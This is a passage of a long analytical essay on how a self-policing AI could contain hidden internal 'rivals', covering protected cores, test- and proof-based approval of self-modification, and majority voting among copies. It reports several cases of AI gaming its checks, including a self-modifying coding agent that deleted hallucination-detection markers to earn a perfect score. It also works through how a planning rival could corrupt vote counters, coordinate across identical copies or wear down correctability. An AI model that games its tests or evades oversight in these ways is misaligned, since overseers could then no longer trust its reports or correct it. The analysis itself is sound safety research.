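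Goldwasser and colleagues prove that similar methods work for several kinds of learned model. When the right answers are close to a linear function or a polynomial, the defence can clean individual answers as they are needed. For another class, which includes shallow decision trees, it can produce a whole clean model. The methods work without looking inside the suspect model or assuming anything about its internal design, but the model must be accurate on average, and some of the methods also need correctly labelled examples.

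This defence depends on the right answers having a known mathematical structure that lets the system rebuild one answer from others. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no such defence can work for every possible task. A unified AI could protect some calculations this way, but nobody knows how to split a question such as whether to approve a new power plant into random questions whose answers combine to give the right one.

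## Can limits on self-modification keep the police out of a rival's reach?

Inspection, restoration and retraining all rely on programs inside the unified AI. A rival that could rewrite those programs would not need to hide from them. Researchers saw a simple form of this problem in the early 1980s, when a program that could edit nearly all of its own code produced a rule that cheated.

### The rule that claimed credit

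*EURISKO* (1983), by Douglas Lenat, describes an AI program of the same name that looked for new concepts and rules of thumb in fields such as mathematics, circuit design and a war game about fleets of spaceships. The program kept a record for each concept, which included the person or rule that had created it and a number from 0 to 1,000, called Worth, that reflected how useful the concept had been. The rules of thumb had records of the same kind, so rules could modify other rules. Even the program's main control loop consisted of records that the program could edit.

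One of the first rules that EURISKO produced, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat could not see what was so good about it, so he began to monitor it. Whenever a valuable new conjecture appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Lenat found this type of trick hard to prevent because the rules had access to all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard he might add. The eventual remedy was a protected core, a small "meta-level" of code that nothing else in the system could modify.

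EURISKO generated many rules and, other things being equal, preferred those with higher Worth, so a rule that happened to raise its own Worth, as H59 did, reinforced itself. The journalist George Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, wrote that H59 had, in effect, "learned how to cheat", but nothing in either account suggests that it modelled the scoring system or planned to deceive it.

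The case is good evidence that such patterns can arise by accident in a system that edits itself, and that they can reach whatever the system leaves open to editing. It is much weaker evidence that a protected core works. Lenat describes the remedy in one sentence and doesn't report what the core contained or whether any later rule got around it. He also looked through the results after every 12 hours or so of running time and deleted bad rules by hand, an outside check that a unified AI would not have. Luck helped at least once, when EURISKO produced a rule to delete all machine-made rules as terrible and happened to delete that rule among the first.

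As Lenat describes it, H59 claimed credit by changing the list of discoverers, which the code that calculated Worth relied on. It didn't change the code itself. To stop H59, a protected core would therefore have had to include the list as well as the scoring code.

### What the core has to contain

A system that judges the future by its present goals has a good reason to leave its core alone, because a successor with different goals would serve the present ones less well. A rival has no such reason, so something has to physically prevent it from changing the core. The core could be stored in read-only memory, like the program that refreshes Castro and Liskov's replicas, or on a separate machine that accepts only a few simple commands. A protected core restricts what a part can do to the rest of the system, unlike Arbital's conditions, which restrict what the part can become.

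The core would need to include the code that approves changes and the code that restores checkpoints. If copies vote, it would also need the code that counts the votes, because a corrupted counter could report any result. It would also have to protect the records that all these programs use. Each addition makes the core larger and harder to verify. An inspector that is a large trained network would not fit in a small core. The core could instead store a cryptographic hash of the inspector's weights, a short number that changes if any weight does, and run the inspector only if its hash matches. But then the inspector can't learn anything new unless the core approves the new version.

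Current AI agents sometimes interfere with safeguards they can reach. ABC News reported that in October 2026 OpenAI described agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

A protected core also needs a rule for deciding which changes to allow in the rest of the system. It can either test each new version or require a proof that the version is acceptable.

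### Approval by test

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is the best-documented recent system that approves its own changes by testing them. It started with a single coding agent, made of a fixed language model and Python code that gave the model tools and instructions. The agent could edit the code but not the model. In each round, the system picked an agent from an archive. That agent studied the logs of its own failures, proposed an improvement and wrote it into a copy of its code.

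The new agent first attempted ten programming tasks, which showed whether it could still edit code. If it could, the system added it to the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent; if not, the system discarded it. In the experiments on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python projects, agents that passed the first stage then attempted 50 more tasks. Only those that solved over 40 percent and ranked among the top two continued to a total of 200 tasks. Higher scores gave an agent a better chance of becoming a parent, but every agent in the archive kept some chance.

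After 80 rounds, the share of SWE-bench tasks solved had risen from 20 to 50 percent. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. Among other things, the agents had acquired more precise editing tools and had begun to try a task several times and choose the best attempt. The gains also carried over to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model that the system had not used during the search. With that model, the original agent solved 19 percent of the SWE-bench tasks and the improved agent solved 59.5 percent.

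Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their parents. A stricter core that rejected every drop in performance would have ended that lineage before it produced the best agent. This is a problem for a unified AI, because the lenient rule that kept those agents would also keep a part that was getting worse in some way that mattered.

The program that kept the archive and chose the parents was fixed, so no agent could alter it. But one agent still defeated a test in a separate experiment, in which Zhang and colleagues tried to stop the language model from faking tool use. When its working text grew very long, the model sometimes made up a use of a tool and its results, then reported that all tests had passed. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model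 was imitating a tool.

One agent earned the perfect score of 2 after only two changes in its line of descent. It had removed the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, so the detector found nothing even though the model could still invent results. Another agent reached 1.67 by honestly reducing the problem, but a system that selected by score alone would have chosen the cheating agent. The researchers had hidden the detector from the agents during self-modification, and found that this kind of cheating was more common when the detector was not hidden. As with H59, the scoring program stayed intact while the evidence it used changed.

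Tests can miss rare behaviour even when the part being tested isn't trying to hide it. If a part does harm in one situation out of 1,000, the chance that 200 random tests all miss it is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82 percent. To get that chance below 5 percent, the system needs about 3,000 tests, and a rival that recognises tests could still pass them all.

Small risks also add up over a long life. If each approved change has a 1 in 10,000 chance of letting in a rival, the chance that at least one gets in over 10,000 changes is about 63 percent. A system that expects to modify itself for thousands of years would need much more confidence in each change than tests normally give. Proof is attractive mainly because it could provide that confidence.

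### Approval by proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a theoretical system that changes itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. The Gödel machine begins with an ordinary program for acting in the world and a second program that searches for proofs. It also has a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its own initial code, what it knows about its environment, and its goal, which is typically to maximize the total reward it will receive over its remaining life. The search program generates candidate rewrites and proofs until it finds a rewrite for which it can prove that

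expected future reward if it makes the rewrite now > expected future reward if it leaves its code as it is.

It then carries out the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the search program. The right-hand side already includes the value of any better rewrite the machine might find by searching longer, so the machine doesn't accept the first small gain if waiting would be better.

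However, the machine must ignore every improvement that it cannot prove, either because its axioms are too weak or because it lacks the time and memory. This would exclude most useful changes. Zhang and colleagues give the example of adding a seemingly helpful program for running tests to a coding agent. Whether it helps depends on how the underlying model was trained, and a tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another. They consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes are beneficial, and none of the changes that raised their agent's score from 20 to 50 percent came with a proof.

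A proof is also only as good as the goal in the axioms. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain two-digit input from outside equals 11. If the machine found a way to make its surroundings always send 11, a rewrite that did this could satisfy the theorem. Like H59, the rewrite would raise the score without doing anything useful.

### Why a system struggles to vouch for its equal

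A Gödel machine may replace even the part of itself that finds and checks proofs. It would be useful to know whether a system can, in general, prove that such a replacement is trustworthy. Löb's theorem makes such a proof difficult, and it also prevents an inspector from certifying all of its own reasoning.

Suppose the current system reasons with a set of axioms and rules called T. It plans to build a successor that also uses T and acts only after proving in T that the action is safe.

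1. By reading the successor's code, the present system can prove that the successor will take an action only if T proves the action safe.
2. To conclude that the action really will be safe, it also needs the statement "if T proves this action safe, then it is safe".
3. It needs this statement for every action the successor might take, because it can't predict which ones a more capable successor will think of.
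4. By Löb's theorem, T can prove the statement only for actions that T can already prove safe. T cannot prove it for all actions in advance without being inconsistent.

The Löbian obstacle is that a system can rely on any proof it has checked itself, but it cannot show beforehand that its successor's proofs will be reliable, even if both use the same rules. A stronger set of axioms can certify a weaker one, but then every successor has to reason with weaker axioms than its parent. A system that started with 100 levels of axioms could certify successors for only 100 generations.

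Research on "tiling agents" looks for ways around the obstacle. The name refers to a safe design repeating from one generation to the next, like tiles across a floor. Some theoretical solutions exist, but they have odd side effects. In one, a system with the usual axioms of arithmetic can trust a successor of equal strength, but it has to believe that standard set theory contains a contradiction. In another, trust depends on an unknown number that falls by one at each step. An outside mathematician can see that the number may be arbitrarily large, but the system itself can't prove that it is above zero. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a post about the original work, acknowledges that nobody can be certain the same difficulty affects realistic AI systems.

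*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) notes that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and sketches some first results for agents that maximise expected value. One result assumes that an agent's success depends only on its outward behaviour, not on how it thinks. For every plan that involves self-modification, there is then a plan without it that produces the same behaviour and has the same expected value. An agent that chooses its entire plan at once therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself.

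Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because a realistic agent has to keep making new decisions, and theorems of this kind are still far from being practical advice. The result would also give a unified AI little protection. An agent that doesn't prefer to change itself may still be indifferent between changing and staying the same. More importantly, the theorem covers only a single agent with a single goal, not a part that wants the whole system to have a different goal. A rival might also break the assumption by making the system worse off for keeping its safeguards, for example by threatening to destroy something if the core stays in place.

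A fixed core avoids part of the logical problem. It never has to certify a replacement for itself, and it can check each proof as it arrives instead of trusting a successor's proofs in advance. The core still can't prove that its own rules are sound, so its designer has to be confident that they are.

### A small checker and a vast proof

A rival usually has an easier job than the inspector looking for it, because it needs only one hiding place. Proof checking gives the inspector the easier job, because checking a proof is routine even when finding it is extremely difficult.

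Suppose a suspect part of the system spends years finding a 10-million-line proof and writes it in a language such as Lean, so a computer can check every step. At a thousand lines a second, checking it would take less than three hours, and nobody would have to read the proof or trust the part that wrote it.

A checker can be small, however sophisticated the search for proofs, because it needs only the axioms and the permitted steps. Schmidhuber's design uses the same principle. Its search program can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule to earlier lines, so it cannot insert an invalid step.

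A unified AI could keep such a checker in its protected core and let its most capable parts write the proofs, including parts it suspects. A correct proof that a change is harmless in some exact sense would hold even if a rival wrote it. The core would have to guard against errors in the checker, because a hostile prover could search for them. Several independently written checkers would help, much as Wheeler's second compiler helps to expose a corrupt one.

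### Which property should the proof establish?

Unlike most mathematical conjectures, "this part contains no rival" has no short statement with an agreed meaning. The core itself has to write down what it wants proved, because a rival allowed to choose the statement could prove something that only sounds reassuring.

Some useful properties are easy to state exactly. A proof could show that a new program never writes to the core's memory, or that it gives the same answers as the old program on every input. EURISKO's edits to its own Lisp code show how the second property could help. Lisp has a fast test, EQ, for whether two items are the same object in memory, and a slower, more general test, EQUAL, for whether they have the same contents. EURISKO tried putting EQ in front of EQUAL, so that the slower test would run only if the fast one failed. This saved time and could never change the answer,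 because an object always has the same contents as itself. EURISKO also replaced EQUAL with EQ, which does change the answer when two separate objects have the same contents. According to Lenat, most of these replacements were bugs. A proof checker could have passed the first kind of edit and stopped the harmful ones without judging what EURISKO was for.

A proof that two programs give the same answers is useful mainly for making a program faster or smaller. A part that learns must behave differently afterwards, so the core has to specify which differences are acceptable. Proving that a part "does not work against the goals of the whole system" would require exact definitions of those goals, of working against them, and of the world in which the part acts. For a large trained network, even a simple claim about behaviour may be too hard to prove. The core might therefore have to rely on proof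 to keep parts away from its memory, and on tests and inspection to judge what goals they pursue.

### Learning without editing code

A core that controls every change to the code can still miss changes in behaviour. Shao and colleagues' coding agent kept the same weights and program throughout, but it refused far fewer harmful requests once it had notes from its own earlier work. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent.

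In another experiment, Shao and colleagues gave a simulated customer-service agent a memory of past cases and tested it every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. That single experience was apparently enough to make it start treating refunds as a way to earn good ratings.

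The same researchers let an automatic search rearrange the steps by which an agent wrote programs. The best arrangement for ordinary programming tasks looked harmless. It had the model write three answers independently and then combined them. On a separate safety test, refusals fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent. The combining step sometimes favoured the most detailed answer, which could also be the most dangerous when the request was harmful.

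Even when the agent's changes are code, checking the new code is not enough. In 25 test cases, agents built on eight models wrote a tool for a harmless task and later had a chance to use it for a riskier one. On average, they acted unsafely in 65.5 percent of cases. In 31 percent, the tool was secure but the agent used it unsafely. A core that approved each tool separately would have had no reason to reject those tools.

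None of these agents contained a rival, so the numbers show how easily behaviour can drift but not how a planner would exploit that. The fixes Shao and colleagues tried helped only partly. Telling the coding agent to treat its notes as references and decide for itself raised its refusal rate from 54.4 to 66.9 percent, still far below the original 99.4. A unified AI could extend its limits to memories, tools and working methods, but its core would then have to judge almost everything the system learned.

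### Staying correctable

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* that approving a system's changes to itself based on its present behaviour misses the main danger, which is that the system can keep behaving well while losing the ability to learn from correction. They call a system "teachable" if, after any series of changes that its rules allow, new corrections can still alter how it thinks and acts in general, not just in the cases that were corrected.

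A simple version of their example has a system that learns from two signals, one for success at its tasks and one for correction by its overseers. Each update to its weights has the form

change = a × (task signal) + b × (correction signal).

If self-modification gradually reduces b, correction has less and less effect, even though the system keeps improving at its tasks and the learning program still runs normally. If each edit lowers b by 5 percent, for example, no single edit looks alarming, but after 60 edits less than 5 percent of the original b is left. This could happen without a rival, because corrections interfere with the system's tasks, but a rival that plans would have a much stronger reason to cause it.

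Wang and colleagues propose approving an edit only if it does not make the system less useful and leaves it sufficiently responsive to correction. The core could check responsiveness by giving a copy of the edited system a fixed set of corrections and measuring how much its general behaviour changes. Wang and colleagues also suggest reserving some of the network's capacity for future corrections and keeping ordinary training away from it. They stress that the agent must not be able to control the program that enforces these conditions, so their proposal still needs the protected core.

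Their experiment adds little support. They trained one version of a small classifier up to a fixed limit and another well beyond it, then gave both the same correction. The correction improved accuracy by 0.50 percentage points in the first version and 0.44 in the second, but the margins of error were 0.39 and 0.33 points, so the difference could easily be chance. The argument therefore depends on its reasoning, which seems sound within its limits, that a system that cannot learn from its inspectors will keep any fault they find.

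Wang and colleagues mainly consider correction by humans or institutions, although they allow that the environment can also correct a system. In a unified AI that polices itself, the corrections would come from its own parts. This makes teachability a risk as well as a protection, because a rival posing as an inspector could use corrections to retrain loyal parts. The core would need to control which parts may send corrections, for instance by accepting only those that carry an inspector's digital signature.

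### A frozen core grows old

Freezing part of a system sacrifices little if the system is bad at improving that part. Lenat had wanted EURISKO to improve its own control code, but its attempts "always resulted in bugs", so protecting some of that code probably prevented very little improvement. A unified AI would presumably be a much better programmer, so the same restriction would prevent more.

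The core would also become outdated. It might check signatures with a method that somebody later learns to defeat, or run on hardware that nobody can replace. A stored list of dangerous actions would omit those that later technologies make possible. Even if nothing outside changed, a rival could spend centuries studying the unchanging core and would need to find only one exploitable flaw.

The system could allow updates to the core, but the update mechanism would then be the most valuable target in the system for a rival. It could make updates rare and slow. If a new core only has to do the old one's job on new hardware, the old core could require a proof that both give the same answers. Such a proof can't settle whether to change what the core permits. For such a change, the system could require agreement from several old copies of itself, stored before the proposal existed, and test the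 new core on an isolated machine for a long time before using it. It would also have to trust the compiler that built the new core, and Thompson's attack shows that a compiler could insert a fault that appears nowhere in the source code.

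## Do redundant copies and majority votes help against a rival that plans?

A unified AI could put every important question to several copies of itself and act on the majority's answer. It would only have to compare the answers, without understanding how the copies reached them. Engineers have long used this method against hardware faults, where it works very well.

### Three copies and a vote

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each of three copies gets it wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The vote goes wrong if exactly two copies fail, which can happen in three ways, or if all three fail:

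3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

With p = 0.01, the majority is wrong about 0.03 percent of the time, so two extra copies cut the error rate by a factor of more than 30. Voting helps only when each copy is right more often than wrong. With p = 0.6, the majority is wrong about 65 percent of the time.

Suppose that a tenth of each copy's failures have a cause that affects all three at once, such as a mistake in the program they share. The copies then fail together on 1 question in 1,000, whatever the voting rule. Their separate failures, at a rate of about 0.009 each, defeat the vote with probability 3(0.009)² − 2(0.009)³, or about 0.00024. The total is about 0.0012, four times the earlier figure, and the shared cause accounts for four fifths of it. Engineers worry about such common-cause failures because adding copies doesn't prevent them, and even a thousand copies would fail at a rate of 0.001.

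If the rival plans, p is a poor guide. Copies that contain the rival may answer correctly for years, then all vote the wrong way on the one question the rival cares about. The result of that vote depends on how many copies contain the rival.

### Reliable computers from unreliable parts

In a long computation, errors can creep in at every step, and the parts that count the votes can fail too. Von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, worked out how to build a reliable machine anyway. One of the components is a "majority organ", which takes three inputs and outputs whatever most of them carry, but makes a mistake of its own with probability ε. If each input is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, the output is wrong with probability

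ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

With η = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, this is about 0.0013, mostly from the organ itself. A machine whose answer comes from one final component cannot be more reliable than that component.

Tripling the whole machine for every step in a calculation 160 steps long would multiply the number of components by 3¹⁶⁰, which von Neumann noted was more than the supposed number of electrons in the universe. The better method replaces each wire with a bundle of wires that carry the same message. A bundle counts as a yes if at least 93 percent of its wires are active, and as a no if at most 7 percent are. After each step, the bundle passes through a restoring layer that moves a nearly unanimous bundle closer to unanimity. In one version, this layer consists of majority organs, each connected to three wires from different parts of the bundle.

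When components fail once in 200 operations, a bundle of 1,000 wires fails about 3 percent of the time, but a bundle of 10,000 fails less than once in a billion operations. Von Neumann calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of about 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. Bundles 25 percent larger would make the computer 1,600 times as reliable.

This steep improvement makes very long computations practical. If a program has w steps and the whole run must succeed with a fixed probability, each step's failure probability must be about 1/w or less. A bundle's error rate falls exponentially with its size, so the size only needs to grow in proportion to log w, and the program takes on the order of w log w operations in total. A program of 10¹⁸ steps needs bundles only about twice as large as a program of 10⁹ steps.

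Often even the logarithmic factor is unnecessary. In *On Networks of Noisy Gates*, Pippenger (1985) showed that unreliable components raise the number needed by at most a constant factor for "almost all" functions with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, in a certain technical sense of "almost all". But some functions do need the extra logarithmic factor. In *On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks*, Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis (1991) proved this for parity, which asks whether an odd number of inputs are 1. Parity is very sensitive to noise because changing any single input changes the answer.

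Forethought cites these results to argue that hardware errors need not limit how long an AI institution could last. But the results assume that components fail independently. Von Neumann acknowledged that real malfunctions depend on one another and on the state of the machine, but he set that harder problem aside. As an example of a shared cause, Forethought describes a meteor that hits a computer and affects all its bits at once.

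A rival that plans could do more damage than random errors affecting the same number of wires, because it can choose its targets. If random errors affect 7 percent of the wires in a bundle, one restoring layer of majority organs reduces them to about 1.4 percent. But an attacker that knew the wiring could corrupt wires that meet at the same organs. Each wire feeds three organs, and two bad inputs are enough to corrupt an organ's output, so the same 7 percent could grow to as much as 10.5 percent. Better wiring might prevent this, but random failures would not reveal the weakness.

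### Voting preserves the program, including its faults

Error correction makes a machine run its program as written. If the program already contains a rival, voting protects the rival as well. A flipped bit that disabled the rival in one copy would count as an error, and the other copies would repair it.

Goals can also drift while every copy runs perfectly, for instance if the concepts that define those goals shift as the AI learns. For drift that is effectively random, Forethought suggests having many systems with slightly different backgrounds judge a question independently and following the majority. If each of 21 systems had a 10 percent chance of drifting, independently of the rest, the chance that most of them would drift is about one in a million.

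Voting would not help if all the copies learned the same wrong lesson. After one well-rated refund, the customer-service agent studied by Shao and colleagues began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. A hundred copies with the same memory would probably have drawn the same conclusion, and their vote would have been close to unanimous.

### Copies that lie to one another

A copy under a rival's control can also send different messages to different copies. Lamport, Shostak and Pease describe this difficulty in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) through a story about generals who surround a city and communicate only by messenger. Some of the generals may be traitors, who can say anything to anyone. A commander sends an order to the lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander sent.

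Three generals cannot solve the problem if one of them is a traitor. Suppose the first lieutenant receives the order "attack" from the commander, but the second lieutenant says he received "retreat". Either the second lieutenant is lying, or the commander gave them different orders. The first lieutenant sees the same messages in both cases, so no rule can give the right result in both.

Four generals can agree despite one liar. The commander sends an order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant passes it on to the other two, and each follows the majority of the three orders received. If one lieutenant lies, the other two still have two correct orders each. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants are loyal and have the same three orders, so they make the same decision. In general, tolerating f liars takes at least 3f + 1 copies, so a system of 100 copies can tolerate at most 33 liars.

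Signatures make the problem easier. If every general signs each message and nobody can forge a loyal general's signature, a lieutenant cannot misreport what the commander ordered. If the commander signs two different orders, the lieutenants will find out when they compare them. The loyal generals can then agree no matter how many traitors there are.

This guarantee ensures only that the loyal copies act on the same message. If 60 of 100 copies served a rival, signatures would help the other 40 agree among themselves, but the 40 would still lose a majority vote. Even with signatures, the system needs a loyal majority to get the right answer from a vote, which means at least 2f + 1 copies if f are disloyal.

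Lamport and colleagues add that if a "malicious intelligence" controls the faulty machine, preventing forgery becomes a cryptography problem. A unified AI would have to give each copy its own secret key after creating it, and store the key where other copies could not read it. It would also need a fixed list of voters, probably in its protected core. Otherwise, a rival could create a thousand new copies and register them all as voters.

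A rival might not need to corrupt any voter. Lamport and colleagues note that their method can ensure that all the processors use the same input, but not that the input is correct. If every copy relies on the same sensor, or on the same summary of a complicated case, a rival that controls that source can mislead loyal copies into voting unanimously for what it wants.

### Do separately written programs fail separately?

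Because a vote can fail when every copy runs the same program, engineers have tried N-version programming, in which several teams each write a program from the same specification, all the versions run on each input, and the majority decides. According to the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), the idea dates from 1978, and cheap AI-written code has led people to experiment with it again.

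The best-known test is by Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that determines from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a program that had already passed several million tests.

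Twenty-three of the programs were right on more than 99.9 percent of the tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the tests. If they had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on about 126. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed appeared in programs from both universities. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds its numbers. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is zero or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer overlooked one of these cases. Knight and Leveson found no ambiguity in the specification that would explain the mistakes, so some parts of the problem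 may have been hard for everyone.

Voting would still have made the system in this experiment about 19 times as reliable. A typical program failed about 700 times in a million tests. The published counts imply that, for three programs picked at random, two or more would have failed together about 37 times in a million on average. If failures had been independent, that figure would have been only about one in a million. Knight and Leveson concluded that the method might still work with more versions, and warned that their result came from one small application. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Hatton later partially replicated the experiment on a different problem and also found that failures were not independent.

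Independence is especially hard to measure in systems that must almost never fail, which is where it matters most. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming it in such systems. If a joint failure must happen less than once in a billion runs, no practical test will produce enough failures to estimate their rate. A unified AI that intended to last for thousands of years would have the same difficulty.

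### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

Language models from different companies share mistakes at least as readily as the students did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would have given 33 percent. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

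Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and design. Faulty answer keys may explain some of this, since two models that correctly answer a mislabelled question will seem to have made the same mistake. But if the trend is real, copies of a highly capable AI would make few errors and share most of them.

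Models that share errors are also worse at judging one another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the rest, the grading model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. An inspector that shared a suspect part's errors would likewise tend to miss them.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models from different companies made forecasts on 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. For people, the usual range is 0.1 to 0.3. With k equally good forecasters whose errors have correlation r, averaging reduces the variance of the error to a fraction

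r + (1 − r)/k

of its original value. For three forecasters with r = 0.77, this is 0.85, so the two extra models remove only 15 percent of the variance. For three people with r = 0.2, it is 0.47. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, since an event that surprises everyone gives everyone an error in the same direction.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) shows how shared errors affect an actual vote on legal questions. The majority of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. Comparing the majority with the best model is a little unfair to voting, because the other 14 included weaker models, but the majority still got many questions wrong that at least one model got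 right.

Majority voting works less well among copies of one mind than among separately written programs or different language models. Two identical copies that receive the same input and use no randomness always give the same answer, so they count as one voter. Randomness helps only to a limited extent. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which programs written by a single model were less varied than the programs in its training data, and changing the model's prompts and randomness settings did not fix this.

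Identical copies would outvote one corrupted by a flipped bit or by an intruder on its machine. But if their shared weights contain a planning rival, every copy contains it. The rival's copies could coordinate without communicating, because each could work out that the others, with the same weights and evidence, would choose the same moment to act.

### Attacking the vote counter

Even if most copies are loyal, some mechanism has to turn their votes into an action. The AI researcher Richard Ngo has pointed out that that mechanism can be a single point of failure. A vote counter may be such a small part of the code that random corruption will rarely hit it, but an adversary that plans would attack it first.

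The obvious place for the vote counter is the protected core, but the system then relies on that core. Ngo speculated about a system with no counter or other overseer, in which the copies would run in parallel and compete for control of the output. Copies that agreed would merge into a stronger unit, those that disagreed would fight, and the majority would overpower the few corrupted copies. Ngo remarked that this begins to look like a model of agency, and almost like politics.

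A majority could act without any program counting votes. Suppose three equally strong motors turn the same valve, and a different copy controls each. If two copies push towards closed and one towards open, the valve closes. To control the valve, a rival would have to corrupt two of the copies or physically reach the valve.

Whether this works for computation depends on the hardware. In Ngo's example, copies share the tape of one Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time, so a corrupted copy could run forever and never give the others a turn. *Self correcting two dimensional arrays* (Gács, 1989) makes a related observation about random faults. Stored information decays unless something actively maintains it, so a computer made entirely of unreliable parts must do a great deal of work in parallel. A theory of reliable serial computers, by contrast,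 has to assume that some part never fails.

The idea also has a weakness that better hardware would not fix. In a fight, the strongest side wins, even if it is smaller. A rival that had secretly gathered more computing power, or had practised fighting, could defeat a loyal majority. Worse, if the system kept whatever won these contests, it would be selecting for parts that are good at seizing control.

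One person experienced in building secure systems replied to Ngo that the idea was still too vague to assess. A designer first has to specify limits on what the adversary can do, since nothing works against an unlimited one, and can then either find a solution or prove that none exists. For example, engineers can design hardware that tolerates up to a certain number of corrupt transistors. Others pointed to Byzantine agreement, but Ngo answered that its participants each produce their own output, like generals who each decide whether to attack, while Ngo wanted many copies to control one output jointly.

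Another reply cited a 2021 construction by Çapuni and Gács, a single-tape Turing machine that can compute for as long as desired despite random noise in its steps. Simple majority correction isn't enough, because it repairs only small, local bursts of errors, and a larger burst is almost certain to occur eventually. Their machine therefore simulates a second machine that stores its information on a larger scale, which simulates a third on a still larger scale, and so on. Over time, the program moves up to larger-scale levels that can withstand bigger bursts.

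Çapuni and Gács show how to withstand random noise, but they do not assume an adversary. A planner could deliberately produce the kind of large, well-placed burst of errors that random noise produces only very rarely. Their construction still suggests that a system can protect its own error correction without an untouchable core, as long as it knows what kind of errors to expect.

Von Neumann's bundles offer another partial solution, since they replace a single counter with thousands of majority organs. Something still has to read the final bundle. Lamport and colleagues mention that the users of a system's output can do the voting themselves. A unified AI has no outside users, but its machines could vote instead. Each power station, for example, could receive signed votes from all the copies and count them locally. A rival would then have to corrupt thousands of counters instead of one to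 take over everything at once. But if they all ran the same counting program, one flaw in it might be enough to corrupt them all.

### Making the copies different

Knight and Leveson doubted that separate development would produce enough diversity by chance. They suggested imitating hardware designers, who look for common ways to fail and change the design to remove them. They mention an aircraft that crashed because one type of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Designers can look for that kind of shared weakness in advance. A unified AI could likewise search for questions that several copies get wrong and train some of those copies differently. But it would find only shared faults that its tests could reveal, so it would miss a dormant rival.

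The AI could make a shared rival less likely by training several lineages separately, with different data, designs and starting weights. Suppose each lineage has a 10 percent chance of containing a rival. If the AI runs seven identical copies from one lineage, there is a 10 percent chance that all seven are corrupt. A seven-member Byzantine system without signatures can tolerate only two corrupt members. If the AI instead runs one copy from each of seven independent lineages, the chance that three or more are corrupt falls to about 2.6 percent, but the chance that at least one is corrupt rises to about 52 percent.

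Diversity thus makes a complete takeover less likely, but it also makes it more likely that at least one copy is a rival. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how well the system can contain a rival in the minority. A lone rival would have a permanent vote and plenty of time to try to subvert the other copies. Rivals from different lineages would probably want different things, but they could still trade votes or join forces against the loyal copies.

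Loyal copies could also become rivals of one another. Forethought warns that if different parts of an institution each maintain their own version of its values, the versions may slowly diverge and lead to conflict. It suggests having one central source interpret the goals, with the other systems aiming to do what that source wants. To avoid a single point of failure, the institution could keep several interpreters and settle their disagreements before anyone acts on the result. The copies would then think differently while sharing the same goals. But if an AI stores its values as a mixture of heuristics and habits, as people seem to, it may be impossible to vary how the copies think without also changing what they want.

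Copies that differ can also help when most of them are wrong. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two different programs and turned the signals red if they disagreed. A unified AI could similarly take irreversible actions only if every copy approved. If three copies each erred independently 1 percent of the time, all three would approve a bad action once in a million cases, and at least one would object to a good action about 3 percent of the time.

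Requiring a unanimous vote lets one loyal copy stop a rival that controls all the others, but it also lets one rival block every action. This is acceptable for a train, which is usually safe when it stops. But a unified AI that could not act during a disaster might do great harm by waiting, and a rival with a veto could threaten to block action in order to get what it wanted.

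## What do genomes and bodies show about policing from within?

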